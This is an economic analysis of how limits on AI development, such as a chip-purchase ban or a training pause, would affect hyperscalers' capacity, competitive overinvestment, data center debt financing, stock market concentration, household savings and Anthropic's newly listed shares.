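If the hyperscalers bought no servers for three years, they would still have about three quarters of their servers, measured by purchase price. Their computing power would probably fall even more slowly at first, because newer chips provide more of it per dollar. Most of the buildings and power connections would outlast all of these servers, so companies could expand again fairly quickly once a limit ended.

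The drop to zero in 2032 comes from the accounting and may not reflect when chips wear out. Companies choose their assets' useful lives, and PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft lengthened them for its data centers in July. Owners often retire working chips because better ones have made them uneconomic to run. If nobody could buy better chips, many old ones would presumably keep running until they failed.

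Companies that spend more on chips and less on buildings have to replace more of what they own, so their capacity would shrink sooner. About 75% of Microsoft's capex now goes on short-lived assets such as chips, up from half a year ago, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026).

A ban on new chips would therefore hurt chipmakers immediately, while cloud companies could keep renting out most of their capacity for years. The ban would slow AI only a little at first, since labs would still have nearly all of today's computing power for training. It would mainly prevent them from getting much more.

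A milder rule could let companies replace old equipment but not expand. Alphabet's depreciation, the part of its assets' cost that it charges to each period, was $8.4 billion in the third quarter. That is about a sixth of its capex, so replacement alone might take only that fraction of its current spending. The fraction would rise over time, because depreciation grew 49% in a year and does not yet include assets still under construction. The rule would still save Alphabet a great deal of cash if it could get out of its contracts. Replacement at the present rate would cost about $34 billion a year, but its supply agreements may oblige it to buy several times that much.

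### Why no company cuts back alone

Competition makes it difficult for any of these companies to cut back voluntarily, even though doing so would free up so much cash. In a simple model of this competition, four equal companies compete for a prize of $1 trillion, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If one company spends x billion dollars and the other three spend S billion between them, it expects to gain 1,000 × x / (x + S) − x billion dollars.

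Each company increases its spending until another dollar would add only a dollar to its expected winnings. With four equal companies, that happens when each spends $187.5 billion. Each then has a 25% chance of winning the prize. That chance is worth $250 billion, so each company's expected profit is $62.5 billion.

| What happens | One company's spending | Its chance of winning | Its expected gain |
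|---|---|---|---|
| All four spend the full amount | $187.5 billion | 25% | $62.5 billion |
| It halves its spending and the others don't | $93.75 billion | 14.3% | $49.1 billion |
| All four halve their spending | $93.75 billion | 25% | $156.25 billion |
| The others halve theirs and it doesn't | $187.5 billion | 40% | $212.5 billion |

If all four companies halve their spending, their odds stay the same and each expects to gain two and a half times as much. But a company that halves its spending alone is worse off, and if the others cut back, it does best by spending more than they do. All four would therefore benefit from a limit that an outsider enforced.

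In July, the BIS published a much more realistic version, *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026). It models companies competing over time for a few dominant positions, with numbers based on company accounts and disclosed deals. In its cautious baseline, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, the amount that would be best for society given what the technology returns. Where demand is less elastic, so that lower prices attract fewer extra purchases, they invest about three times the efficient amount. In that case, new capacity does more to take revenue from rivals and less to serve new customers.

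About $245 billion of the $730 billion in capex would be excess under the baseline, and nearly $490 billion under the higher estimate. This is a loose use of the model, which was not built to assess a single year's budget for four companies. Evidence that token usage grows faster than prices fall gives some reason to prefer the lower figure.

The BIS also used this kind of model in its annual report, where it warned that intense competition could lead companies to over-commit, "leaving all firms vulnerable to disappointments in AI payoffs" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Rungcharoenkitkul adds that the rush to commit early, often with borrowed money, makes a bust more likely.

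The simple contest is misleading in several ways. Its prize stays at $1 trillion however little anyone spends, so the four companies together would do best by spending almost nothing. Real data centers serve customers, and building more data centers can make the prize bigger. In the BIS baseline, the efficient cut is one third, so halving spending would cut too much, though it would cut too little in the case with less elastic demand. The simple contest also assumes that companies can choose their spending from scratch, but Alphabet has already promised much of its budget to suppliers.

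It also leaves out everyone except the four competing companies. When all four halve their spending, the $375 billion they save is lost sales for their suppliers. Hyperscalers might quietly welcome a limit that binds all of them, but their suppliers would not. Companies outside the agreement would also gain ground, and an American limit would not bind ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba or Baidu, the four Chinese companies in TrendForce's count.

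Some economists doubt that the race explains most of the spending. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, treat the spending as a bet on a rare productivity boom. They note that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment, and they infer from that investment how large a boom would justify it. If they are right, companies are spending this much because they expect AI to raise output enough to justify it, and cutting the spending would give up real output.

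The two explanations are compatible, since companies can overspend on something valuable. Recent sales suggest that customers want the capacity. Microsoft's Azure cloud grew 48% in the third quarter and Amazon's cloud grew 39%, and Amazon's chief executive said that customers were taking up new AI chips almost as fast as the company could install them. But the labs are among the biggest customers, so limiting how fast they improve their models could reduce some of the demand that cloud companies are building for, even if every data center remained legal.

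## The debt behind the data centers

If demand for data centers falls short, lenders could lose money along with the cloud companies. The largest technology companies used to pay for data centers mostly out of their own income. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that the five hyperscalers' capital spending will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. They are borrowing much of the difference, and they will owe interest even if AI improves more slowly than they hoped.

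### Six ways to borrow

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. Computing equipment accounts for two thirds of that, and the land, buildings and power supply for the rest. Buildings far outlast chips, so the two suit different lenders. Companies raise the money in six main ways, which often overlap. For example, a private credit fund might lend to a special-purpose vehicle whose only income is a lease.

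| Form | Who provides the money | What backs it | Who bears a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds | The whole company's income | Shareholders, then bondholders |
| Lease | The site's owner and the owner's lenders | The tenant's promise to pay rent | The tenant for as long as it can pay, then the owner and its lenders |
| Special-purpose vehicle | Banks, private credit funds, bond investors | One site and its contracts | The vehicle's owners, then its lenders, unless someone has guaranteed the debt |
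| Loan secured on chips | Banks, private credit funds | The chips, often with customer contracts | The borrower's shareholders, then the lender |
| Private credit | Funds that invest for pension plans, insurers and savers | Depends on the deal | The borrower's owners, then the fund's investors |
| Convertible note | Hedge funds and other investors | Usually no particular asset | Shareholders, then noteholders |

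Corporate bonds are the simplest form of debt and probably the safest for the lender. An Alphabet bondholder has a claim on the company's search advertising as well as its data centers. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Most hyperscalers have high credit ratings, but weaker companies have to sell high-yield or "junk" bonds, which pay more interest because default is more likely. According to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), AI companies accounted for 41% of new US high-yield borrowing, excluding refinancing, in roughly the first half of the year. At the end of 2025, they made up 1% of a standard high-yield index.

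A lease makes loans possible, although it is not formally a loan itself. A developer signs a tenant, shows the lease to a bank and borrows against the promised rent. A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company set up to hold the site, the lease and the debt.

Neoclouds often borrow against their chips. If a neocloud stops paying, the lender can seize the chips and sell them or rent them out, but the chips lose value whenever a better generation appears. Some chip designers therefore guarantee a minimum resale value and bear part of the loss, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) puts chip-backed loans at just over $20 billion. That total may grow much larger, since JP Morgan expects AI chips to need more than $2 trillion of funding over five years.

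Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks, on terms the public rarely sees. The Bank of England cites an OECD estimate that the share of private credit going into AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. Convertible notes pay interest like a bond, but holders can swap them for shares, so lenders accept a lower interest rate. Anthropic's convertible notes became a bigger liability as the company's value rose, because the right to swap them became more valuable. In a slowdown, that right could lose value, and holders would then want cash back instead of shares.

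### Meta's Louisiana and Texas projects

Meta shows how a company can get a data center without putting most of the debt on its own balance sheet. The arrangement in Louisiana works roughly as follows:

1. Meta and Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, set up a separate company to own the site.
2. That company borrows most of the construction cost. Lenders are willing because Meta has committed to use the site.
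3. Meta contributes a minority share of the cost.
4. When the site is ready, Meta starts paying rent.
5. The separate company pays its lenders out of the rent, and its owners share what is left.

Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of the Louisiana project and of a similar one in Texas. The two should cost $41 billion together, so Meta's share is $8.2 billion and other investors and lenders must provide the remaining $32.8 billion. Meta starts paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029.

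Ramzanali puts the Louisiana site at $27 billion and notes that this does not appear on Meta's balance sheet as a debt or an asset. Meta reported $59 billion of long-term debt for 2025, so including the site would have raised the total by nearly half. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, flagged the treatment as a "critical audit matter" but approved it. By the end of 2025, technology companies had at least $120 billion of debt in similar off-balance-sheet vehicles.

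Ramzanali compares these vehicles to the ones Enron, an energy company, used to hide debts and bad assets before it collapsed in 2001. The comparison seems too harsh for Meta, because enough of its deal is public for analysts to argue about the accounting. But investors who look only at Meta's reported debt will underestimate what it has promised to pay. They may also underestimate how much a slowdown could hurt the lenders, who depend on two sites that will earn no rent for another two or three years.

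### The size of the borrowing

By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing, about five times the total for all of 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the source of this figure, the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability. Such borrowing made up about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Bank of England's equivalent share is lower, at 8%, because it counts only the hyperscalers' bonds and compares them with a much wider market. The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt is now outstanding, excluding private loans.

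Seven companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) have more than $3 trillion of obligations that don't count as debt, which is the larger figure that made headlines. More than $1 trillion is for leases they have signed that have not yet begun. Another $2 trillion or more is for guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays for a minimum amount even if it uses less.

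This total adds up payments due over many years without discounting the later ones, and the Fed cautioned that it is "not directly comparable" with debt. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the number from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it was their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies were about 4%, or some $120 billion. Alphabet's purchase commitments alone would be about a quarter of the total, and most of that money buys computing hardware. A chip order commits Alphabet to spending that may turn out to be a mistake, but it does not mean the company has borrowed money.

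The Bank of England's total for hyperscalers, slightly more than $4 trillion, includes debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The $1.1 trillion and the private loans matter more than either of the larger totals for judging who might default.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

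Labs often buy chips and cloud services from their investors, an arrangement known as circular financing. In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and a $7 billion gross profit. It ends up with $3 billion less cash and $10 billion of the lab's shares.

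If the lab does well, the chipmaker has made a good investment. If the lab fails, its shares are worthless and the chipmaker has in effect given away chips that cost it $3 billion. The chipmaker's own shareholders could lose far more, because they may have priced its shares as if that $7 billion profit would recur every year.

The real deals are more complicated. Ramzanali lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among both the largest investors in OpenAI and its largest suppliers. Nvidia also owns stakes in most neoclouds, including CoreWeave, and OpenAI is both an investor in CoreWeave and a customer. Suppliers can also support customers without buying shares. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations at a campus in Ohio. Nvidia would have to pay if specified tenants became insolvent or failed to pay what they owed. The guarantee takes effect as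 leases start and shrinks over 20 years.

Equipment makers also financed their customers during the dot-com boom, when Lucent, Nortel and Cisco funded more than $10 billion of purchases. Suppliers usually do this with loans, and Ramzanali thinks buying shares in customers on today's scale is new. Shares are riskier than loans for the supplier, because lenders get paid before shareholders, but safer for the lab, which owes no interest on shares and can't default on them.

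Circular financing matters less when more of the money comes from outside the circle. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from outside, from businesses that use Claude for their own work. OpenAI spends far more than it earns, so much of what it pays suppliers has to come from investors. A slowdown that made investors less keen on OpenAI would reduce both its orders and the value of its suppliers' stakes in it.

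### When a site cannot pay its interest

An invented example shows how a slowdown could lead to defaults. A data center costs $10 billion, and its owners borrow $8 billion of that at 7%, so they owe $560 million a year in interest. The site earns $900 million a year after running costs, which leaves $340 million after interest. If a slowdown cuts the site's earnings by 40%, to $540 million, the owners are $20 million short of the interest they owe.

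The site has lost much of its value, even though the shortfall looks small. A buyer who wants a 9% return would pay $10 billion for a site that earns $900 million a year but only $6 billion for one that earns $540 million. If the lenders took over the site and sold it for $6 billion, the owners would lose their whole $2 billion and the lenders would lose $2 billion, a quarter of what they lent.

This assumes the owners pay only interest. If they also had to repay the loan itself in equal yearly payments over 20 years, they would owe about $755 million a year, and a 17% fall in income would be enough to leave them short.

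Now suppose that a large, profitable company has signed a long lease on the site at a rent that leaves $900 million a year after running costs. If rents elsewhere fall by 40%, the tenant still has to pay the old rent, so the lenders still get their interest. The tenant pays $360 million a year more than the space is worth, or $3.6 billion if the lease has ten years left. A hyperscaler could absorb that loss, but a neocloud probably couldn't.

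The lease delays the lenders' problem and may remove it, if the rent pays off the loan before the lease ends. But many borrowers plan to replace old loans with new ones, which may cost more. The Bank of England's July report includes a scenario in which AI shares fall sharply and the extra interest that companies pay over government bonds rises by 3.5 percentage points. If the loan in the example came due then, the borrower's rate could go from 7% to 10.5% on the new loan.

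| Situation | Yearly income | Yearly interest | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $900 million | $560 million | $340 million |
| Income falls 40%, no fixed lease | $540 million | $560 million | −$20 million |
| Market rents fall 40%, strong tenant on a fixed lease | $900 million | $560 million | $340 million |
| Fixed lease, but the loan comes due and now costs 10.5% | $900 million | $840 million | $60 million |

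In the last case, the owners have almost no margin even though the site is full and its tenant pays on time. A slowdown that scared lenders enough could therefore hurt even borrowers who have lost no customers.

The effect on lenders also depends on the type of limit. A limit on training would leave existing sites with their tenants, at least until the leases ran out or a lab could no longer pay. A ban on buying new chips might even help lenders who hold old chips as security. It might also help those who have lent against older buildings, which the Bank of England fears could become outdated if they can't house the latest equipment. A ban on new construction would be much worse for anyone who has lent against a half-built site.

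Defaults at a few sites would mainly hurt their owners and lenders, but they would threaten financial stability if many institutions held similar loans and nobody could tell which ones were in trouble. Lenders may then lend less to everyone, including companies that have nothing to do with AI. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and various private lending funds hold the riskier slices of this debt. The Fed counts "close to $1 trillion of exposure" at the largest US banks, though this includes ordinary dealings with big technology companies and electric utilities. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned on November 16 that opaque financing can make selloffs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides."

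A slowdown could also help borrowers outside AI. The Bank of England thinks AI's demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. If so, less AI borrowing would make credit a little cheaper for governments, homebuyers and other businesses, provided the slowdown didn't set off a panic first.

### What the authorities have warned about

The Bank of England's warnings have grown stronger within a year. Its *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 noted that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside investors and lenders, mostly as debt. In July 2026 the Bank judged that the modest stock of AI debt had so far contained the risk, but that this was "changing at pace". The *Financial Stability Report* of November 26, 2026 called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made stress more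 likely to spread from one area to another. It added that recent market swings had caused little spillover and that the UK financial system had held up well.

The ratings agency Moody's warned in July that capital spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave. But The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that Moody's had little doubt about the first four companies' investment-grade ratings. Moody's rated Oracle two notches above junk, with a negative outlook, and S&P rated it one notch above junk.

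The Fed's November 13 report was its first in at least two years with a section on data center debt. It described the banking system as sound and resilient, but 87% of the 23 market contacts surveyed for the report named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. The Bank for International Settlements had already warned that competition could push AI companies to over-commit.

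These warnings are mostly about disappointing sales or a change of mood among investors, and none is about a deliberate slowdown. But the Bank of England said that the hyperscalers' commitments could come under strain "if expectations around future AI revenues were revised down", and a serious slowdown would probably lower those expectations.

### A repeat of 2008 or of the dot-com bust

Ramzanali wrote *After the AI Crash* in March 2026 for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, to help Congress prepare reforms before a crash. He describes two ways AI investment could collapse. In the milder one, most of the damage stays in the technology industry, as it did after the dot-com boom. Neoclouds and builders go bankrupt, and shareholders lose a lot of money. In the other, which he compares to 2008, creditors lose so much that they cut lending to other industries, and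 some insurers and investment funds may fail.

He thinks the second is a real possibility because AI investment is so large and because its financing resembles what came before the 2008 financial crisis. Lenders have packaged data center loans into securities and sold them on, more than $20 billion worth in 2025. Debt sits in vehicles that outsiders can hardly see into. Private credit also puts the money of pension plans, life insurers and ordinary savers at risk. In early 2026 Blue Owl, Meta's partner in Louisiana, restricted investors' withdrawals. Such restrictions prevent a rush to sell loans at any price, but they also leave savers unable to get their money out.

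Parts of his case for AI's size are weak or out of date. He cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for over 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Bivens's much lower figures. He also contrasts trillions of dollars of investment with the $17 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together earned in 2025, but Anthropic alone earned that much in the third quarter of 2026. However, the borrowing has also grown quickly since March, so higher revenue doesn't settle the matter.

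The argument that the financial damage from a slowdown would be contained rests on the strength of the biggest borrowers. If the seven companies in the Fed's count pay 5% on their debt of about $800 billion, their interest comes to $40 billion a year, less than a quarter of the cash that Amazon's operations alone generate. A slowdown would also reduce their need to borrow where their contracts let them build less.

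AI debt also differs from the debt that brought down banks in 2008. Those banks relied on short-term loans, which lenders could refuse to renew within days. Most AI debt so far runs for more than ten years, according to the Bank of England. Far fewer borrowers would therefore need new loans at the same time. Loans for chips may have to be shorter, and this protection would weaken as such loans became more common.

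The Bank tested part of this in a July scenario in which US shares fall 45% over six quarters and UK output ends up 2.2 percentage points lower. It concluded that UK banks could withstand this, because they had already passed stress tests at least as severe. The scenario is harsher than anything a short delay between model generations is likely to cause, but it did not test American banks or the private funds that hold much of the riskier debt. Government bond markets also kept working in the scenario, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could have been more serious if they hadn't.

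On present evidence, a slowdown would be more likely to bankrupt some weaker borrowers than to bring down the financial system. Ramzanali reports that CoreWeave, the obvious example, had $14 billion of debt, nearly a third of it due in 2026, against about $5 billion of revenue in 2025. Damage approaching that of 2008 would probably require hyperscalers to stop honoring their leases, or lenders to panic about companies that could still pay.

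That judgment depends on how much debt is outstanding when a limit takes effect. If companies keep issuing debt at this year's pace and repay little, the total will grow from the Fed's figure of $1.1 trillion to more than $2 trillion around the end of 2027.

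## How far stock markets and household savings depend on AI

Shareholders usually lose money before lenders do, and AI's shareholders have much more at stake. Investors hold about $1.1 trillion of publicly traded AI debt. The AI-linked companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, are worth roughly $25 trillion on a narrow count and $42 trillion on a broad one. Millions of people own shares in some of these companies through a pension or retirement account, often without having chosen the shares themselves.

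### How a few companies come to dominate an index

The S&P 500 weights each company by its market value, which is its share price multiplied by the number of shares that trade freely. In a hypothetical index of three companies worth $6 trillion, $3 trillion and $1 trillion, the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. If the largest company loses 20% of its value, the index falls by 12% (0.6 × 20%). If the smallest company loses 20%, the index falls by 2%.

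Now suppose the largest company doubles in value and the others don't change. It is then worth $12 trillion out of $16 trillion, so its weight rises to 75%. A fund that tracks the index doesn't have to buy anything to match the new weight, because the shares it already owns have doubled in value.

Nvidia made up 7.1% of the S&P 500 in March, according to Westmount Fundamentals' *S&P 500 Top 10 Stocks by Weight 2026*. That is about 35 times the 0.2% it would make up if all 500 companies had equal weights.

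### Which companies to count

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together made up 17.3% of the index in March. In *Choppy Chips*, Didio (2026) calculated for the company that runs the index that chipmakers made up 19% at the end of June, up from 4% at the end of 2019. Adding the two shares gives about 36% for the companies at the center of the AI boom.

*Everything to Everyone*, a note from the investment firm NewEdge Wealth, divides companies like these into those that spend on AI infrastructure and those that receive the money. A limit on buying chips would mainly hurt the second group.

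Wider counts add companies with looser links to AI. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) used a J.P. Morgan strategist's list of 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. A Goldman Sachs count cited in *AI Trade Risk* (Suresh, 2026) gave a slightly lower share in April, up from about 25% in 2022. The broadest count, from the website BestBrokers and reported in Compare the Cloud's *S&P 500 analysis*, includes 58 energy and power companies, most of which would still sell electricity to homes and factories if every data center closed.

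Official sector labels don't show how much of the market depends on AI either. The information technology sector includes Apple, which earns most of its money from phones, but leaves out three of the four big cloud spenders. Amazon is in consumer discretionary, while Meta and Alphabet are in communication services. Alphabet alone makes up 60.3% of that sector, according to Chapman's *35/20 Vision* (2026).

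| Companies counted | Share of the S&P 500 | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 17.3% | March | Westmount Fundamentals |
| Chipmakers | 19% | June | Didio |
| Information technology sector | 38% | June | Didio |
| Goldman Sachs' AI-linked stocks | Nearly 45% | April | Suresh |
| 41 AI-related companies | 48.7% | October | Bianco |
| 218 companies in the "AI value chain" | 62% | July | Compare the Cloud |

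None of these figures measures how much of a company's value depends on AI. Alphabet, for example, would still have its search business if AI stopped improving. The chipmakers' 19% is probably the most useful figure for judging a slowdown, because so much of their value depends on orders that a limit might reduce.

Savers can't easily avoid AI by switching funds. NewEdge Wealth found that Caterpillar, which makes gas turbines for data centers as well as bulldozers, had become the second-largest weight in the Dow Jones Industrial Average. Alphabet was the largest company in a leading index of "value" stocks, which investors often buy to avoid fashionable technology companies. But Bianco found that AI-related shares and the rest of the market had recently shown a slight tendency to move in opposite directions. If that continued, gains elsewhere would partly offset a fall in AI shares, though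 most shares tend to fall together in a panic.

### The comparison with 2000

The market is more concentrated than it was at the height of the dot-com boom. The ten largest companies made up almost 40% of the S&P 500 by mid-2025, a level last seen in the mid-1960s, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *In the Shadows of Giants*. *Is the S&P 500 still diversified?* (Greenberg, 2026) reported that their share had reached a record 43% by July 2026.

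An investment theme's share of the index is harder to compare across eras than the share of the ten largest companies. According to Bank of America data in Goelzer's *Weekly Market Update* (2026), technology, media and telecoms made up about 41% of the index at their peak in the late 1990s, and railroads made up about 63% in the late 1800s. Bianco's 49% for AI is above the dot-com peak, but he used his own list of 41 AI companies instead of the bank's ten, and a longer list generally produces a higher share.

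Chipmakers offer a clearer comparison because they are a single industry in both periods. NewEdge Wealth put their weight in May at more than double the 2000 peak. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip stocks now make up 14% of U.S. market cap* (2026) relays a similar increase for the whole US market, from about 7% in 2000 to 14%.

Today's chipmakers earn large profits, which many dot-com companies never did. Their expected operating margin rose from about 30% to 44% in nine months. NewEdge attributes this to surging sales, and notes that chipmakers' margins have usually fallen back after rising. In his EPI overview, Bivens put the ratio of share prices to earnings for the whole market at about 40, higher than in 1929 and exceeded only around 2000. He added that technology stocks had outperformed the rest of the market by less than they did around 2000.

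### Who owns the shares

The richest 10% of Americans own around 90% of the equity market, according to Ghaffary and Curran in *Global capitalism bets it all on AI future, alarming voters*. EPI puts households' total holdings at about $40 trillion, so the richest 10% would have about $36 trillion and everyone else about $4 trillion.

The United States has roughly 133 million households. If the whole market fell by 25%, those in the richest tenth would lose about $680,000 each on average, and the rest about $8,400 each. Many of the rest would lose nothing, because they own no shares. The Federal Reserve's 2022 *Survey of Consumer Finances* found that about 58% of families owned shares, counting retirement accounts.

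More than half of voters might therefore see the balance of at least one account fall, but probably not many more than one in ten would lose enough to change how they live. The main exceptions are people of moderate means close to retirement. Someone with $300,000 in a retirement account, 60% of it in shares, would lose $45,000 and have little time to make it back.

When share prices fall, the kind of pension determines who bears the loss. In a 401(k) or similar account, the saver's own balance falls. In a traditional pension, the employer has promised a fixed income, so it has to cover the shortfall. If the employer is a city or a state, taxpayers may have to pay, including those who own no shares.

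Pension funds abroad are exposed too. The United States makes up nearly 55% of the global equity market, up from 30% two decades ago, according to the IMF's *Rising Financial Stability Risks*. If the American part of a global index fund resembles the S&P 500, about $27 of every $100 invested in the fund is in the 41 companies that Bianco counted.

Pension plans have roughly 70% of their assets in US markets, according to a Financial Times article quoted in *AI concentration; doing our Pension Regulator’s head in while driving the FTSE100* (Tapper, 2026). Three quarters of the largest plans have begun moving up to 10% of their assets out of the US, citing the risk of an AI bubble and American economic policy. Selling shares before a slowdown protects the plans from losses on them, but the buyers take on that risk.

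### What a fall would do to spending

People spend a little more when their shares rise and a little less when they fall, which economists call the wealth effect. EPI uses a standard estimate of about two cents of spending for each dollar of stock wealth. The figure for housing wealth is two or three times as high.

Bivens considered a fall of about a quarter in share prices, which would lower the price-to-earnings ratio from 40 to 30. Households would lose about $10 trillion. If they spent two cents less for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. That is roughly 1% of US consumption, which is about $21 trillion a year.

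The same method works for a fall confined to AI shares. The first three rows below assume that AI shares fall by an arbitrary 30%, other shares keep their value, and households hold shares in the same proportions as the S&P 500.

| What falls | Household loss | Cut in yearly spending | Share of US consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four cloud companies and the chipmakers, by 30% | $4.4 trillion | $87 billion | 0.4% |
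| The 41 AI-related companies, by 30% | $5.8 trillion | $117 billion | 0.6% |
| The 218 companies in the broadest count, by 30% | $7.4 trillion | $149 billion | 0.7% |
| The whole market, by 25% | $10 trillion | $200 billion | 1.0% |

Bivens thought that even the $10 trillion loss probably wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession, though it would be a heavy drag on growth. Relative to the size of the economy, the loss would be about half of what households lost after 2006, much of which was in housing. But a slowdown that hit share prices would probably also reduce data center construction, adding to the drag on growth.

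The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* argues that American households are more exposed to shares than they were in 2000 and that rich people have driven recent growth in consumption. This makes the economy more sensitive to the stock market, but it isn't a reason to raise the two-cent figure for the rich, because they own most of the shares and any average per dollar of stock wealth already mainly reflects their spending. Their spending is also other people's income, so a builder or a waiter with no savings could lose work because a customer's portfolio had shrunk.

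### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 in the largest initial public offering on record, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81 billion. AP's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) reported that the shares rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Within a week they had fallen below $83, as Thomas Terrats wrote in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026). By December 4 they were about 45% above the offering price.

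Those prices imply that Anthropic has about 18 billion shares and sold only around 5% of the company in the offering. The shares it sold were worth about $118 billion in early December, or 0.3% of American households' equity holdings. Savers are much more exposed to Anthropic's suppliers than to Anthropic.

Most index funds don't have to buy Anthropic's shares yet. The S&P 500 normally admits a company only after it has traded for a year and its total earnings over a year are positive. Markets Media's *S&P Does Not Change Megacap Eligibility for Indices* reports that S&P Dow Jones Indices, which owns the index, declined in June to relax its rules for very large companies. Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter could keep it out of the index until late 2027. S&P Dow Jones Indices did change the rules of its total-market indices, so some savers may become part-owners sooner.

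Owning the shares brings almost no control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, published by Fortune in October 2026, describes two arrangements:

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. Its power has no end date, though it can be amended.
- A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. This lasts until fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days.

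Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they will keep their voting power when they do. Public shareholders who wanted the company to race ahead could not replace the board or outvote the founders.

Shareholders could still sell their shares, which could lower the price. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of its staff's shares, and staff might then leave for a competitor. How much that matters depends on how soon the company needs more cash. It could probably ignore its share price for a couple of years, but its spending commitments are too large for it to do so indefinitely. Amazon and Google can also apply pressure as suppliers, regardless of their voting power.

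So shareholders have little control over Anthropic's pace, and its founders could slow down or speed up against investors' wishes. In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce it. Investors still bought the shares, perhaps because they accepted the risk or doubted that those conditions would be met.

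Founders also control the votes at Meta and Alphabet, but not at Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia, whose managers have more reason to fear angry shareholders. Investors are therefore likely to push harder against a slowdown at Nvidia, which would lose orders, than at the lab that has asked for a slowdown.

### Taiwan and South Korea

Some of the heaviest exposure is outside the United States. Technology made up 69% of a broad index of South Korean shares at the end of June, according to Didio. A 30% fall in technology shares would take about 21% off that index, compared with 11% off the S&P 500. Companies classed as chipmakers made up 29% of the South Korean index, up from 6% at the end of 2019. The 29% probably excludes Samsung, which index providers class as a hardware company.

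The Korean index rose 169% in the year to June and then fell 10.9% in the first half of July. Much of the rise came from the memory-chip maker SK Hynix and companies connected to it. Korean savers have therefore seen how quickly these gains can reverse, even without any government limiting AI.

Taiwan's exposure comes mainly through TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips. TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung together made up 24% of the MSCI Emerging Markets Index in May, according to NewEdge Wealth, and accounted for all of the index's gains since the end of 2025. An American who bought a fund tracking that index to spread risk therefore has nearly a quarter of the investment in three companies that supply the same data centers.

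In South Korea, a cap on chip purchases would hurt more than shareholders. Samsung's workers threatened to strike for a share of its profits and won record bonuses in the chip division, which angered workers in other industries. Ghaffary and Curran report that the government has begun looking for ways to redistribute the windfall. If it starts paying for public programs out of chip profits, a slowdown could also hurt Koreans who have never owned a share or worked at Samsung.

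## What a slowdown would do to share prices

How much shareholders would lose from a slowdown depends on how strict it is and how much growth they expected. In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, an investor with about a third of his wealth in the memory-chip maker Micron, estimated on his blog, Bayesian Investor, that a harsh international pause would make shares in chipmakers and big cloud companies fall heavily. Less than four months later, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. On the next trading day, chip shares fell but most of the big cloud companies' shares rose.

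### McCluskey's two-year pause

In McCluskey's scenario, job losses and alarming accidents persuade governments in late 2027 to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. For two years from the start of 2028, an international agency restricts data centers above a threshold, set at roughly the level of the best AI released in 2026. He did not try to predict how the agency would enforce this. He assumed that it would make AI progress five times slower, and added these assumptions:

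- Spending on training falls by 90%. Computing power gets cheaper as a result, so customers buy more inference, which offsets some of the loss.
- Other high-performance computing slows by 15%, because regulators can't perfectly separate harmless research from the kind they want to stop.
- Robotics carries on almost as before.
- Regulation continues after the pause, and AI improves at half the unregulated rate.
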